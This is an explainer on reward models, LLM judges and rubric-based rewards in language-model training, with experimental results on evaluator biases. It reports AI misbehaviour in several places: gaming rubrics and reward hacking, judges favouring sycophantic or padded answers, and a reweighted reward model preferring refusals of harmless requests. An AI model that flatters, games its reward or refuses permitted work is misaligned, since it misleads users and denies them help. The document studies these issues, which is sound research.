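A feature score takes almost no compute to run, and it needs few labels because it has only a handful of weights to fit. A reward model needs many more labels. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' work and spent much of their own time training the labelers and checking their judgements. In their study, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8.

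Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the benefit of training depends on the number of comparisons, M, and on how far the policy may move, measured by its KL divergence K. Their result is roughly

gain in quality ∝ √min(log M, K).

The formula resembles one for picking the best of many random draws. The best of a thousand draws from a normal distribution is well above average, but the best of a million is only moderately better. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the achievable gain by about 41 per cent. Letting the policy move much further than log M adds no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

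The derivation assumes that the qualities of different answers are unrelated, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A real reward model does generalise from one answer to another, but the formula still fitted well when Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao's with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

Labels also go out of date as the policy's answers change. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained four generations of reward models, and the number of comparisons grew from about 11,000 for the first to about 65,000 for the last. More than 8,000 of the comparisons added in the final round were between summaries by policies trained on the previous reward model, since these were the most likely to expose its mistakes.

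The curve fitted by Gao and colleagues can be used to estimate how much such updates help. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score is β · d · log k higher than with a single reward model. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four stages would raise it from 1.36 to about 3.2. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues hadn't tested. It also leaves out the cost of collecting new comparisons at each stage.

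Switching to a new base model can also mean training a new reward model. Reward models worked badly with policies from a different model family, so Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model rather than download the finished reward model.

For a small project, this upkeep may not be worthwhile. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write long stories. They decided against a trained reward model, partly because it would need its own training pipeline and could become outdated as the policy changed. Instead, they prompted Gemini 3 Flash to grade every story against a detailed rubric, which cost about $60 per training run.

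## How do language models judge answers in production training?

Rajendhran and colleagues ran a small project, but companies that train very large models have also turned to language models to judge open-ended answers in words. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, both describe using such judges in reinforcement learning. How a judge works depends on what its prompt contains and the form of its verdict.

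| Form | What the judge reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The prompt and two answers | The better answer |
| Direct scoring | The prompt and one answer | A number, for example from 1 to 10 |
| Token-probability scoring | The prompt and one answer | An average of the possible scores, weighted by probability |
| Generative reward model | The prompt and one or more answers | A written judgement, usually with reasoning before the verdict |
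| Reference comparison | The prompt, one answer and a trusted answer | Whether, or how closely, the two agree |
| Rubric scoring | The prompt, one answer and a list of criteria | A score for each criterion |

Developers often combine these forms. A generative reward model can, for example, reason about an answer and then score it against a rubric.

### From a verdict to a number

Comparing two answers is the easiest task for a judge, but GRPO requires a numerical reward for every answer. One simple way to get one is to compare all the pairs in a group and reward each answer with the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of four, an answer that beats the other three gets 1 and an answer that beats two gets 0.67. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 6 for a group of four to 28 for eight and 2,016 for 64. Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. To address this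 when ranking finished models, Rajendhran and colleagues had the judge compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons.

Forced choices also produce a winner when all four answers are equally good. The answers' win shares can differ by chance, and GRPO gives these differences the same weight as real ones.

Direct scoring needs only one judgement per answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a direct-scoring prompt that lists qualities for the judge to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. The judge has to decide how to weigh these qualities, and a score of 7 doesn't show which ones the answer lacked. Whole-number scores also lead to ties, and if every answer in a group gets a 7, the policy learns nothing from that group.

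Token probabilities can break such ties. Before the judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to each possible number, so the developer can use the average

score = Σ k · P(k)

instead of the one number that the judge would have written. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 6 with probability 0.1, a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.3. For another answer, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely score is 7 both times, but the averages are 7.2 and 6.8. This works best when the judge answers at once. A judge that reasons first has often settled on a verdict by the time it writes the number, so nearly all the probability falls on one score.

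### Judges that reason first

By reasoning before it gives a verdict, a generative reward model can redo a calculation or trace what a piece of code does.

Developers can train a judge's reasoning by reinforcement learning if they have correct verdicts to check its verdicts against. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a judge to read the record of a coding agent's work and predict whether the resulting code passes its tests. The first stage of training used worked examples of the reasoning, but only 8.7 per cent of the data had them. For the rest, the judge wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of +1 if its final yes or no matched the test result and −1 if it didn't, with a KL penalty to keep it near the first-stage model. Because the reward depended only on the verdict, the judge could learn any way of reasoning that led to correct verdicts. Such a judge is useful because it can also assess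 code that has no tests.

Judges that reason before answering can produce weaker policies than judges that answer at once. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter policies against judges of the same size and rated the policies on an Elo scale, where a higher rating means winning more comparisons. With off-the-shelf judges, the policy trained against the reasoning judge reached a higher peak, but the order reversed when the judges were trained for the task. The policy trained against the immediate judge then peaked at 961, up from 476 with the off-the-shelf version, while the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803.

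The second policy's rating then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy that had trained against the off-the-shelf reasoning judge for just as long. One set of experiments on small models doesn't settle which format is better, but it does show that a developer can't choose between judges by comparing only the best point of each training run.

### Comparing with a reference answer

A reference answer makes the judge's task easier, since it only has to decide whether two answers agree. This helps when a correct answer can take several forms, such as "0.5", "1/2" and "half", which an exact text comparison would treat as different. But a reference doesn't make a weak judge reliable. In the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the small judge was given the correct answers, and its scores still ruined a mathematics model.

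References are less useful for essays or advice, because an answer can differ from the reference in almost every sentence and still be just as good. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) therefore uses the reference as a guide for writing a list of criteria. Its instructions describe the reference as an ideal answer that may not cover everything.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A rubric lists what a good answer should do without fixing the words or the structure. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as

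r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y),

where cₖ is a criterion, s is the judge's score for it and wₖ is its weight. This is the same weighted sum as a hand-crafted feature score, with the judge's assessments in place of counts. A criterion can therefore be something that no short program can measure, such as whether an explanation would make sense to a beginner.

Some rubrics apply to every prompt, and others to only one. Training sets contain thousands of prompts, so developers often have a language model write the prompt-specific rubrics. For *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each prompt with seven existing answers ranked from best to worst, then wrote three to five criteria and gave each a whole-number weight from 1 to 5. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses four kinds of criteria. Essential criteria cover facts and safety checks without which the answer fails, important criteria cover reasoning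 and completeness, optional criteria cover style and extra depth, and pitfalls cover common mistakes.

To see how a rubric becomes a GRPO reward, suppose a user asks what to do about a washing machine that won't drain, and the policy writes four answers. Answer A covers everything but rambles. B explains only how to clean the filter. C repeats the question's wording at length and gives no advice. D is concise, but explains only half of how to clean the filter and doesn't say when to call a repair technician. The judge scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

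| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to switch off the power first | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to clean the filter | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Explains how to check the hose | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Says when to call a repairer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contains nothing irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward (out of 15) | | 14 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| GRPO advantage | | 1.20 | −0.46 | −1.39 | 0.65 |

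The mean reward is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 5.41, so A's advantage is (14 − 7.5) / 5.41 = 1.20. The update makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely. A score based on length and keywords would rank an answer like C first, but here the update pushes C down the most.

If the developer decides that users want less rambling, they can raise the last weight from 1 to 5, which puts D ahead of A, 15 points to 14. This requires no new labels and no retraining of the judge.

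When the judge misgrades one answer, it can also change how training treats the others. Suppose C mentions a power switch, and the judge wrongly gives it full marks for the first criterion. C's reward rises to 5, the same as B's, and both now have an advantage of −0.96. The mistake about C has more than doubled how strongly training discourages B, although B's advice was correct but incomplete.

### What can go wrong in a rubric

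Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, point out that a requirement missing from the rubric earns no direct reward, while one that appears twice under different names gets too much weight. Vague wording leaves the score up to the judge's interpretation. To reduce these problems, they had a language model propose 15 to 20 qualities for each writing task, merge them into five to eight, and then describe what each level of each quality looks like.

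Their reward is the sum of the judge's scores divided by the highest possible sum. A quality scored out of 16 therefore counts 1.6 times as much as one scored out of 10, even though the formula has no explicit weights. They discarded groups in which every answer got the same reward.

This procedure raised scores on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, by 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with having a model write the rubric directly. The advantage was the same before and after reinforcement learning, so the better rubrics must have helped mostly in other ways. They were used either to choose the example texts that the policy first learned to imitate or as guidance, since the policy in *Writer-R1* also reads the rubric before it writes.

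Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques express more but are hard to turn into a score. Descriptions of several performance levels fall between the two.

These formats can become elaborate, as in the rubric that Rajendhran and colleagues used for stories. Six qualities, such as narrative arc and character depth, are worth up to 100 points together. Ten kinds of fault can lose a story up to 151 points, and open-ended bonuses and penalties can add or subtract up to 8 points each. The judge must cite evidence from the story for its scores.

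Even with a detailed rubric, all the stories in a group may get similar scores, especially late in training. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore added a human-written story to each group of five machine-written ones. The human story doesn't affect the group's mean or standard deviation, but it gets its own advantage, multiplied by a factor that rises from 0 to 0.4 early in training. If the machine-written stories have rewards of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58, and the human story has a reward of 0.70, the human story's advantage at the full factor is 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.54) / 0.028, or about 2.3, which pulls the policy strongly towards that story.

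### Where the idea came from

Training on a language model's judgements became prominent with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, which a language model used to criticise answers and choose the better of two. Its choices replaced human labels about harmfulness in the data for a reward model, which then scored the policy's answers. The judge therefore influenced the policy indirectly, whereas the newer methods use its verdict as the reward.

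Shan and Shao date two later steps to 2024. Rule-based rewards, despite the name, used rules written in ordinary language directly as rewards for safe behaviour. OpenAI's deliberative alignment likewise applied one fixed set of principles to all prompts.

Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. The constitution is a probability distribution P(R) over possible criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, and the rubric for a particular prompt x comes from the narrower distribution P(R | x). For a question about a medicine, the principle "be honest" might become the criterion "says that the dose for children is unknown".

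This view also explains one risk of training on a single rubric. Several rubrics could describe a good answer to the same prompt, and a policy trained on only one can adapt to incidental details of its wording. Averaging the reward over several rubrics would reduce the influence of those details. Most systems with prompt-specific rubrics still use one per prompt.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot disclose

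*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that judges its own answers. For tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several answers and ranks them by comparing pairs, using three sets of rubrics. One expresses the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant, another is meant to prevent reward hacking, and people on Moonshot's data team wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria can be mandatory, but K2 can weigh the others against its own priorities, so its verdict isn't a fixed weighted sum like the one in the washing-machine example.

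Moonshot first taught K2 to judge by fine-tuning it on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with answers to tasks that have checkable solutions, which can reveal when K2 has preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Moonshot argues that this practice also improves K2's judgement on tasks without a right answer. That is plausible for spotting faulty reasoning in an essay, but there is less reason to expect it for humour or style, because correct answers in mathematics give a judge no practice in assessing them.

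K2's training also combines LLM judges with programs. A program checks length or style requirements that code can measure, while an LLM judge handles instructions that need interpretation. A further check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed the instruction. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to find sentences with factual claims that the material given to the model doesn't support, and used it as a reward model.

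In the next version, Moonshot expanded its use of model judges. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models that score general tasks and supplement verified rewards for agents that write code, search or produce finished work such as documents. These models assess qualities such as relevance, level of detail and visual appeal. For a coding agent, tests can establish that a program works, and the reward model can then assess how helpful users would find it. Moonshot varies the rubrics by task type so that the policy can't adapt to a single standard.

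DeepSeek departed further from older practice by dropping conventional reward models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, it prepared training data with rubrics and used a generative reward model to evaluate the answers. The policy itself serves as that reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing.

These rewards reach the released DeepSeek-V4 models indirectly. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different domains with GRPO. It then used on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2.

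| | *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | *DeepSeek-V4* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable results | Known answers and code tests | Rules, with generative reward models added for some agents | Rules or test cases |
| Open-ended tasks | Pairwise ranking against rubrics | Generative reward models with several rubrics | Generative reward model with rubric-guided data |
| The judge | K2 itself | Generative reward models that follow Moonshot's criteria | The policy itself |

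In all three, programs check mathematics and code where they can, and language models judge most of the rest. Moonshot's later model, *Kimi K3* (2026), also went through reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. Its rewards plausibly follow the same pattern, but the list of domains doesn't establish that.

Constitutional AI (2022) and deliberative alignment (2024) are evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have trained models with written principles. They don't show what the rest of the industry does, or how either company trains its models in 2026.

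A similar mixture appears in research on agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the rewards for these agents into fixed rules, LLM judges and learned reward models. A rule can check that the agent reached the right web page or that a transaction went through. Such checks are more reliable than LLM judges but cover fewer tasks. Hu and colleagues report that this tradeoff is leading developers to combine several kinds of reward.

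### Why developers accept a judge's costs

Judges are used mainly because most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, and without a judge or a reward model they could not be part of reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* explicitly gives this reason for its self-judging method, which lets subjective tasks benefit from reinforcement learning alongside mathematics and code.

Developers can also read and edit a judge's criteria. Shan and Shao list interpretability and control among the main reasons for using rubrics, because a conventional reward model gives a single score without an explanation. Rajendhran and colleagues found that models trained towards their rubric's positive qualities wrote overwrought prose, so they added overwrought language to the rubric's list of faults. With a conventional reward model, they would probably have had to collect new comparisons and retrain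 it.

The third reason is that human labels are expensive. A conventional reward model needs extensive annotation, whereas *DeepSeek-V4* reports better performance with a small but varied set of labels. DeepSeek attributes this to the policy's ability to reason through unfamiliar tasks. However, the comparison is between whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning, from rubrics or from training the policy to judge.

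DeepSeek and Moonshot also expect judges to improve along with the policy. A policy that judges its own answers changes with every update, but it may make the same mistakes as a judge that it makes as a writer. A model that has learned a false statement as fact is likely to include it in an answer and then mark the answer as accurate. Moonshot's updates on checkable tasks can correct some of these errors, but only where a check exists. Shan and Shao warn that criteria that change together with the policy can drift in a feedback loop.

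Judging costs little in small experiments. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 50 steps with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Each step used 32 prompts with eight answers each, for a total of 12,800 answers, and the judge checked each answer against about seven criteria. The judging cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer. For the long stories of Rajendhran and colleagues, judging made up about an eighth of the total cost of a training run.

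A word count still takes far less compute than a language model judge, and it is immediate. A judge has to process the whole answer, and a judge that reasons has to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The policy can't learn from a group of answers until their rewards arrive, so one slow judgement can hold up an update. Research reports add to the delay because they are long. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* used a judge with 235 billion parameters and room for 131,072 tokens of text to evaluate them.

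*RankBuffer* and Zhao and colleagues wrote their rubrics before training and kept them fixed, which saves time and holds every answer to the same standard throughout training. But fixed rubrics don't adapt to new faults, such as the overwrought prose, unless someone notices the faults and revises the rubrics.

### How good does the judge have to be?

A judge can reward only the qualities it recognises, but it may not need to be the most capable model available. *QUBRIC* (2026) changed only the judge and kept the training data, rubrics and starting policy the same. Policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge were about as good as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge or a leading proprietary model. A detailed rubric may reduce how much ability the judge needs, because checking whether an answer meets a specific criterion is easier than deciding what makes an answer good.

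The judge must also be able to tell a policy's answers apart. *QUBRIC* found that the 235-billion-parameter judge gave every answer in a group the same pass or fail verdict slightly less often than the other judges did, so the policy could learn from more groups. Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't measure this. When *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained policies against versions of one judge saved at different points in its training, the most accurate version didn't necessarily produce the strongest policy.

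More training against a judge can also stop improving the policy. In *Autorubric*, the average rubric score given by the training judge rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two.

Judges can have different preferences even when training with them produces equally good policies. In *QUBRIC*, the proprietary judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, rewarded longer answers, and the policy trained with it hit the length limit more often.

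## Do learned evaluators still favour surface features?

Learned evaluators still favour surface features, although the bias varies a lot between evaluators and between features. Reward models and LLM judges score responses higher for padding, jargon, flattery and certain stock phrases. Developers can reduce these biases in several ways, but most of these make something else worse.

An accuracy benchmark can miss these biases because an evaluator that relies on a shortcut such as length often still picks the right answer. Testing for a bias therefore requires pairs of texts that differ in one surface feature but have the same content.

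### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (mentioning many points without developing any). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote its answers to contain more of it.

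Rewriting can also change an answer in unintended ways. GPT-4o therefore rewrote each altered answer again, this time to remove the feature, and the evaluators compared the two rewritten versions. Both had been rewritten, so the side effects of rewriting should mostly cancel out.

The evaluators were three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models trained on the open dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote was the standard.

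The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases, compared with about half for random choices. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Noise in the human votes explains some of the disagreement, but the raters agreed with each other most on vagueness, where the reward models did especially badly. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues rated the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

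Favouring a feature isn't a fault if people favour it too. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time, people did so at roughly the same rate, and the two conflicted on only 12.6 per cent of these pairs. But the reward models chose the longer answer 60.1 per cent of the time, while people chose it only 33.7 per cent of the time.

Longer answers win most votes on Chatbot Arena, but they often contain more information, whereas GPT-4o was instructed to make the answers here longer without changing anything else. The reward models hadn't fully learned to distinguish added length from added information.

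The LLM judges' preferences conflicted most with people's on length and vagueness. The judges also chose the more flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Newer models have since replaced all three judges, so these figures may not describe current models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one answer contained a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models had apparently learned a stronger preference from a mild tendency in the data.

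Imbalance in the training labels works best as an explanation for lists and jargon. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the labels correlated with the feature about as strongly as people's choices in the experiment did, so imbalance can't fully explain why the reward models' choices differed from people's.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with more data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They trained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer to the altered one. With enough such pairs, the models should come to associate the feature with worse answers.

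With 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, the average rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Scores on RewardBench, the general accuracy benchmark, hardly changed. The table shows the effect on each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the model chose the answer with more of it | Change in conflict with people | 95% interval for the change in conflict |
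|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. On structure, the model's preferences already matched people's before the correction, and training on the new pairs made it penalise a format that people liked. The method always penalises the feature it targets, so it works only for features that people rarely want.

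It is easier for a model to match how often people choose longer answers than to learn when they choose them. The model chose the longer answer much less often, but its agreement with people barely improved, so it must have switched to the shorter answer on many pairs where people preferred the longer one.

The gains may also be smaller outside the experiment, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test answers using the same rewriting instructions. A reward model that learned to recognise GPT-4o's vague rewrites may be worse at spotting vague writing by people.

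### Reweighting the training data

*Patterning in Practice* changes how much each training pair counts but leaves the answers unchanged. It uses RM-Bench, which presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In Easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the wrong answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. An evaluator that ignored style would score about the same on all three kinds of comparison.

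The starting point was a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained on the Skywork data. It scored 87.6 per cent on Easy, 70.6 on Normal and 42.4 on Hard, so it often chose the wrong answer when that answer looked better.

The method estimates how each training pair contributes to this gap. It makes many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model and records each copy's loss on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. If copies with a low loss on a certain pair also tend to have a low loss on the Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The estimate is a covariance:

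effect of pair j on the Hard loss = −Cov(Hard loss, loss on pair j − average training loss).

A negative effect means that extra weight on the pair should lower the Hard loss. The method then solves for weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, since a model that relies on style does too well on Easy. Pair j gets the weight 1 + α · sⱼ, where sⱼ comes from this calculation and α controls the strength of the correction. About 5 per cent of the pairs got negative weights. For those, the method swapped the labels, so the model learned to prefer the answer the dataset had marked as worse.

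Retraining with these weights raised Hard accuracy to 56.6 per cent, averaged over five runs, and lowered Easy accuracy to 73.6 per cent. The gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17. But overall accuracy stayed almost the same, at 66.4 per cent compared with 66.9. The model relied less on style without becoming better at recognising correct answers.

The weights came from RM-Bench, so the Hard result isn't independent evidence. On RewardBench 2, which the researchers used only to choose settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

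### A length-only correction

Of the surface features measured, length correlated most strongly with the new weights, so a much simpler method might have worked as well. *Patterning in Practice* tests this with a run in which the weight depended only on how much longer the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The table compares accuracy in single runs.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
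|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only correction had the best Hard score, but it replaced one bias with another. The model now did better when the correct answer was shorter or plainer, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points.

The comparison isn't quite a fair test of correcting for length, because the correction was very strong. It gave a pair negative weight once the chosen answer's length advantage was 0.4 standard deviations above average. A weaker correction might have done much better, but the researchers hadn't tried other strengths. Still, the result shows that a developer can overcorrect for length, and that the overcorrection would look like a success if the developer checked only the hardest comparisons.

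### What reweighting damaged

Patterning also had a serious side effect. RM-Bench includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response answers the request and the wrong one refuses it. On the Easy version of these comparisons, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent, so the corrected reward model scored the refusal higher almost half the time.

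The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. Useful answers are normally longer than refusals, so correcting for length in these pairs also works against helpfulness. The pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped.

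Resetting their weights to 1 brought accuracy back up to 83.0 per cent without reducing the gain on the Hard comparisons. Because the weights apply to individual pairs, a developer can find the pairs responsible for a fault and test the explanation.

A more detailed version of the method set separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and the two kinds of safety question. With this version, accuracy on the harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points, but the gain on Hard comparisons was smaller, at 10.2 points, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

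Computing the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. Developers can reuse them on other models to some extent. The weights from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 on a Llama model.

### Other ways to correct a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* also describes several alternatives. One of them, SteerRM, requires no retraining. It finds activity inside the reward model that corresponds to Markdown formatting and suppresses it when the model scores an answer. On one 8-billion-parameter model, SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.5. Patterning lowered Easy accuracy by more, but the two methods started from different reward models.

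Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the reward model two outputs and trained one of them to absorb the effect of length. The developer can then use the other as the reward. The method requires knowing which feature to isolate, so it can't help with a bias nobody has noticed.

Moya and colleagues (2026) proposed adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, its Bradley–Terry loss is

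−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when d is 0, and rises to 0.81 when d is 1. A reward model that gives a padded answer an extra point therefore pays a penalty, and so does one that takes a point off. Counterfactual pairs lack this second safeguard, since they always push against the feature. Moya and colleagues proved that ties reduce reliance on irrelevant features in a simplified model, but finding pairs that are truly equal in quality is still an open problem.

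The largest improvement in these results came with better data. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama did very well on the Hard comparisons and also scored 97.0 per cent on the Easy ones, so its accuracy on Hard hadn't come at the expense of Easy. A version of the same size built on Qwen3 scored about 16 points lower on Hard, so the base model matters too.

A reward model that does well on RM-Bench can still have other biases. *Patterning in Practice* reports that Fein and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and found persistent biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty, position, sycophancy and the style of particular language models.

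### Position, verbosity and self-preference in LLM judges

Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. Comparing each pair in both orders, as Rajendhran and colleagues did, shows how large the bias is. Suppose a judge picks answers from model A 70 per cent of the time when they come first and 40 per cent when they come second. The 30-point difference measures the position bias, and the average, 55 per cent, estimates how often the judge would pick A without the bias.

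Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of position but can't recover information the judge never used. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every model a win rate of 50 per cent, so it helps to check how often the order changes the verdict on a pair, as well as the average.

Verbosity bias means favouring a longer answer even though the extra text adds nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for it directly by rewriting answers to different lengths. A developer can avoid much of the problem by setting a target length. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) set one after an early trial in which language models wrote missing sections of research papers. Without a length limit, some sections were two or three times as long as the human originals, and the extra length tended to raise their scores. Some of the extra text may have been useful, so the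 trial doesn't cleanly measure verbosity bias in current judges.

Self-preference means that a judge favours its own writing over equally good writing by others. A high score for its own writing does not show self-preference, because the writing may deserve that score. A better test is to have several models write answers and judge all the answers, then check whether each model scores its own higher than the other models do.

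Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges. Each model wrote a missing abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion for a high-quality paper, at about the same length as the original. The judges compared the two versions in both orders and preferred the model's in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. The preference held even when one company's model judged the other's writing, so self-preference can't fully explain it. Both judges seem to favour the kind of prose that language models write.

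Another possibility is that the models wrote better sections than the experts. Li and colleagues assume that the experts' sections were better, which is plausible for papers selected for their quality, but their blind tests with human readers didn't include the experts' sections.

### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Splitting the judgement into criteria made the result more extreme. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write general instructions for producing a rubric for each missing section. Under the resulting rubrics, the model's section outscored the expert's every time.

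Typical rubrics of this kind listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. The models scored well by summarising the whole paper in every section, while the experts lost points for details they had left out on purpose. Even if each criterion was reasonable, the total score could reward the wrong thing. Counting how many of a paper's points a section mentions is much like counting keywords, even if the judge understands every point.

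Li and colleagues then used expert writing to improve the instructions. Their method repeated these steps:

1. A language model writes a rubric for each missing section, following the current instructions.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the expert's section and a model's section.
3. Another language model sees the scores and the cases where the expert lost, and revises the instructions to widen the expert's lead.

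The revising model was told to look for real differences in quality and ignore superficial signs of authorship. A limit on the length of the instructions kept it from simply adding more criteria.

The trial used eight papers for revising the instructions and five for checking them. On the five held-out papers, the experts' sections scored 4.2 points below the model's before the revision and as much as 2.8 points above afterwards. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections. The new rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and staying within the purpose of the section.

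A rubric trained to put human writing first seems to have learned something about quality, and not only how to recognise human writing. Human writing outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for papers rated high quality, 0.95 for medium and 0.37 for low. If the rubric had only detected human authorship, the leads should have been similar in all three groups.

These rubrics also provide some evidence on self-preference. On the held-out papers, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored its own sections 1.35 points below the experts', while GPT-5.6 scored the same sections 1.79 points below. This difference could reflect mild self-preference, or the two judges may use the scale differently. When the rubric writer could see the expert's section, the two judges' gaps were almost the same, at 2.51 and 2.49 points. GPT-5.6 didn't consistently rank itself first, scoring its own paper sections below those of Claude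 Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its own stories below those of four other commercial models.

### Does training on the new rubrics improve writing?

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using the learned rubrics and a much larger Qwen model as the judge. They did the same for continuing published stories and writing Wikipedia sections, with separate rubrics for each task. GPT-5.6 scored the results on a scale where the human originals are set at 10.

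| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

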